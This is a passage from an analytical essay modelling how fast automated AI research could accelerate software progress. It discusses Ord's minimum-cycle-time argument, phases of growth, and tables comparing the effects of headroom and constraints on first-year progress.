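Ord gives an example of how a rising growth rate can wrongly suggest an asymptote. If a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on, it grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date.

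He considers it very unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. An AI system might redesign the tools and prompts around itself in seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out. Better pretraining takes months. If each cycle has a minimum length and improves software by a fixed percentage, progress goes through four phases:

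1. Human researchers produce ordinary exponential growth.
2. Automation shortens the cycles, so the growth rate rises and progress is faster than exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Software approaches its ceiling and levels off.

The acceleration therefore ends once the cycles can't get any shorter, possibly long before the ceiling matters.

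This argument still applies to the retraining variant, which accounts for what a company gives up to shorten training but sets no minimum training time. With an r of 3.6 and 11 OOMs of headroom, the variant's pace peaks at about 300 times the pace just after full automation, so training has to become 300 times shorter. A 30-day run would take less than two and a half hours. With 16 OOMs, it would take about ten minutes. Forethought's note mentions one limit on shortening training, which is that the method works only if a company can split training across enough chips running in parallel.

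A minimum cycle time also changes which results depend on headroom. The next table compares the standard model with one in which software can't double more than once a week, an arbitrary limit. Both models use r = 3.6, p = 0.3 and f = 8.

| Headroom | Fast phase, no minimum | Fast phase, one-week minimum | First-year progress, no minimum | First-year progress, one-week minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
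| 6 OOMs | 3.1 months | 11 months | 6.0 years | 5.9 years |
| 11 OOMs | 2.9 months | 20 months | 10.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 16 OOMs | 2.8 months | 29 months | 15.8 years | 6.4 years |

A one-week minimum for each doubling nearly reverses the effect of headroom. Extra headroom now adds little to the first year's progress but lengthens the fast phase by many months, because each extra doubling takes another week. Ten years of progress in one year becomes impossible at any headroom, since it requires a doubling every four and a half days, but three years of progress in one year remains easy to reach.

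There are no good measurements of the minimum cycle time. Ord suggests that regulators could require leading companies to report how long their current cycles take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### A constraint that binds after four OOMs

How much a constraint reduces the importance of headroom depends on what the constraint does once it binds. A run with an r of 2.4, a p of 0.3 and an f of 8 takes 3.6 months to improve software by 4 OOMs, or 32 doublings, with 6 OOMs of headroom, and 3.2 months with 11 or 16. If a constraint appears at that point, the ceiling will have had little effect by then.

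After that, the constraint could do one of three things. It could prevent the pace from rising any further, as a minimum cycle time might. A severe shortage of experiments could make additional labour useless, so that progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Or software could stop improving altogether, for example because of a limitation in the system that started the process. The table gives the progress in the first year, in years of AI progress:

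| What happens after 4 OOMs | Headroom of 6 OOMs | Headroom of 11 OOMs | Headroom of 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5.8 | 10.1 | 14.6 |
| The pace can't rise further | 5.8 | 10.1 | 14.6 |
| Extra labour stops helping | 5.4 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Software stops improving | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Capping the pace makes no visible difference. With 11 orders of magnitude of headroom, software is doubling every 11 hours when the cap takes effect, so the run still completes most of the remaining doublings within weeks. With 6 orders of magnitude, the pace has already peaked before the cap takes effect. The one-week minimum had a much larger effect because it applied after only a few doublings.

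When extra labour stops helping, the difference between the forecasts with the lowest and highest headroom shrinks from 8.8 years of progress to 2.8. Headroom still matters a little then, because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster when the ceiling is close. All three forecasts are the same only if there is a complete stop.
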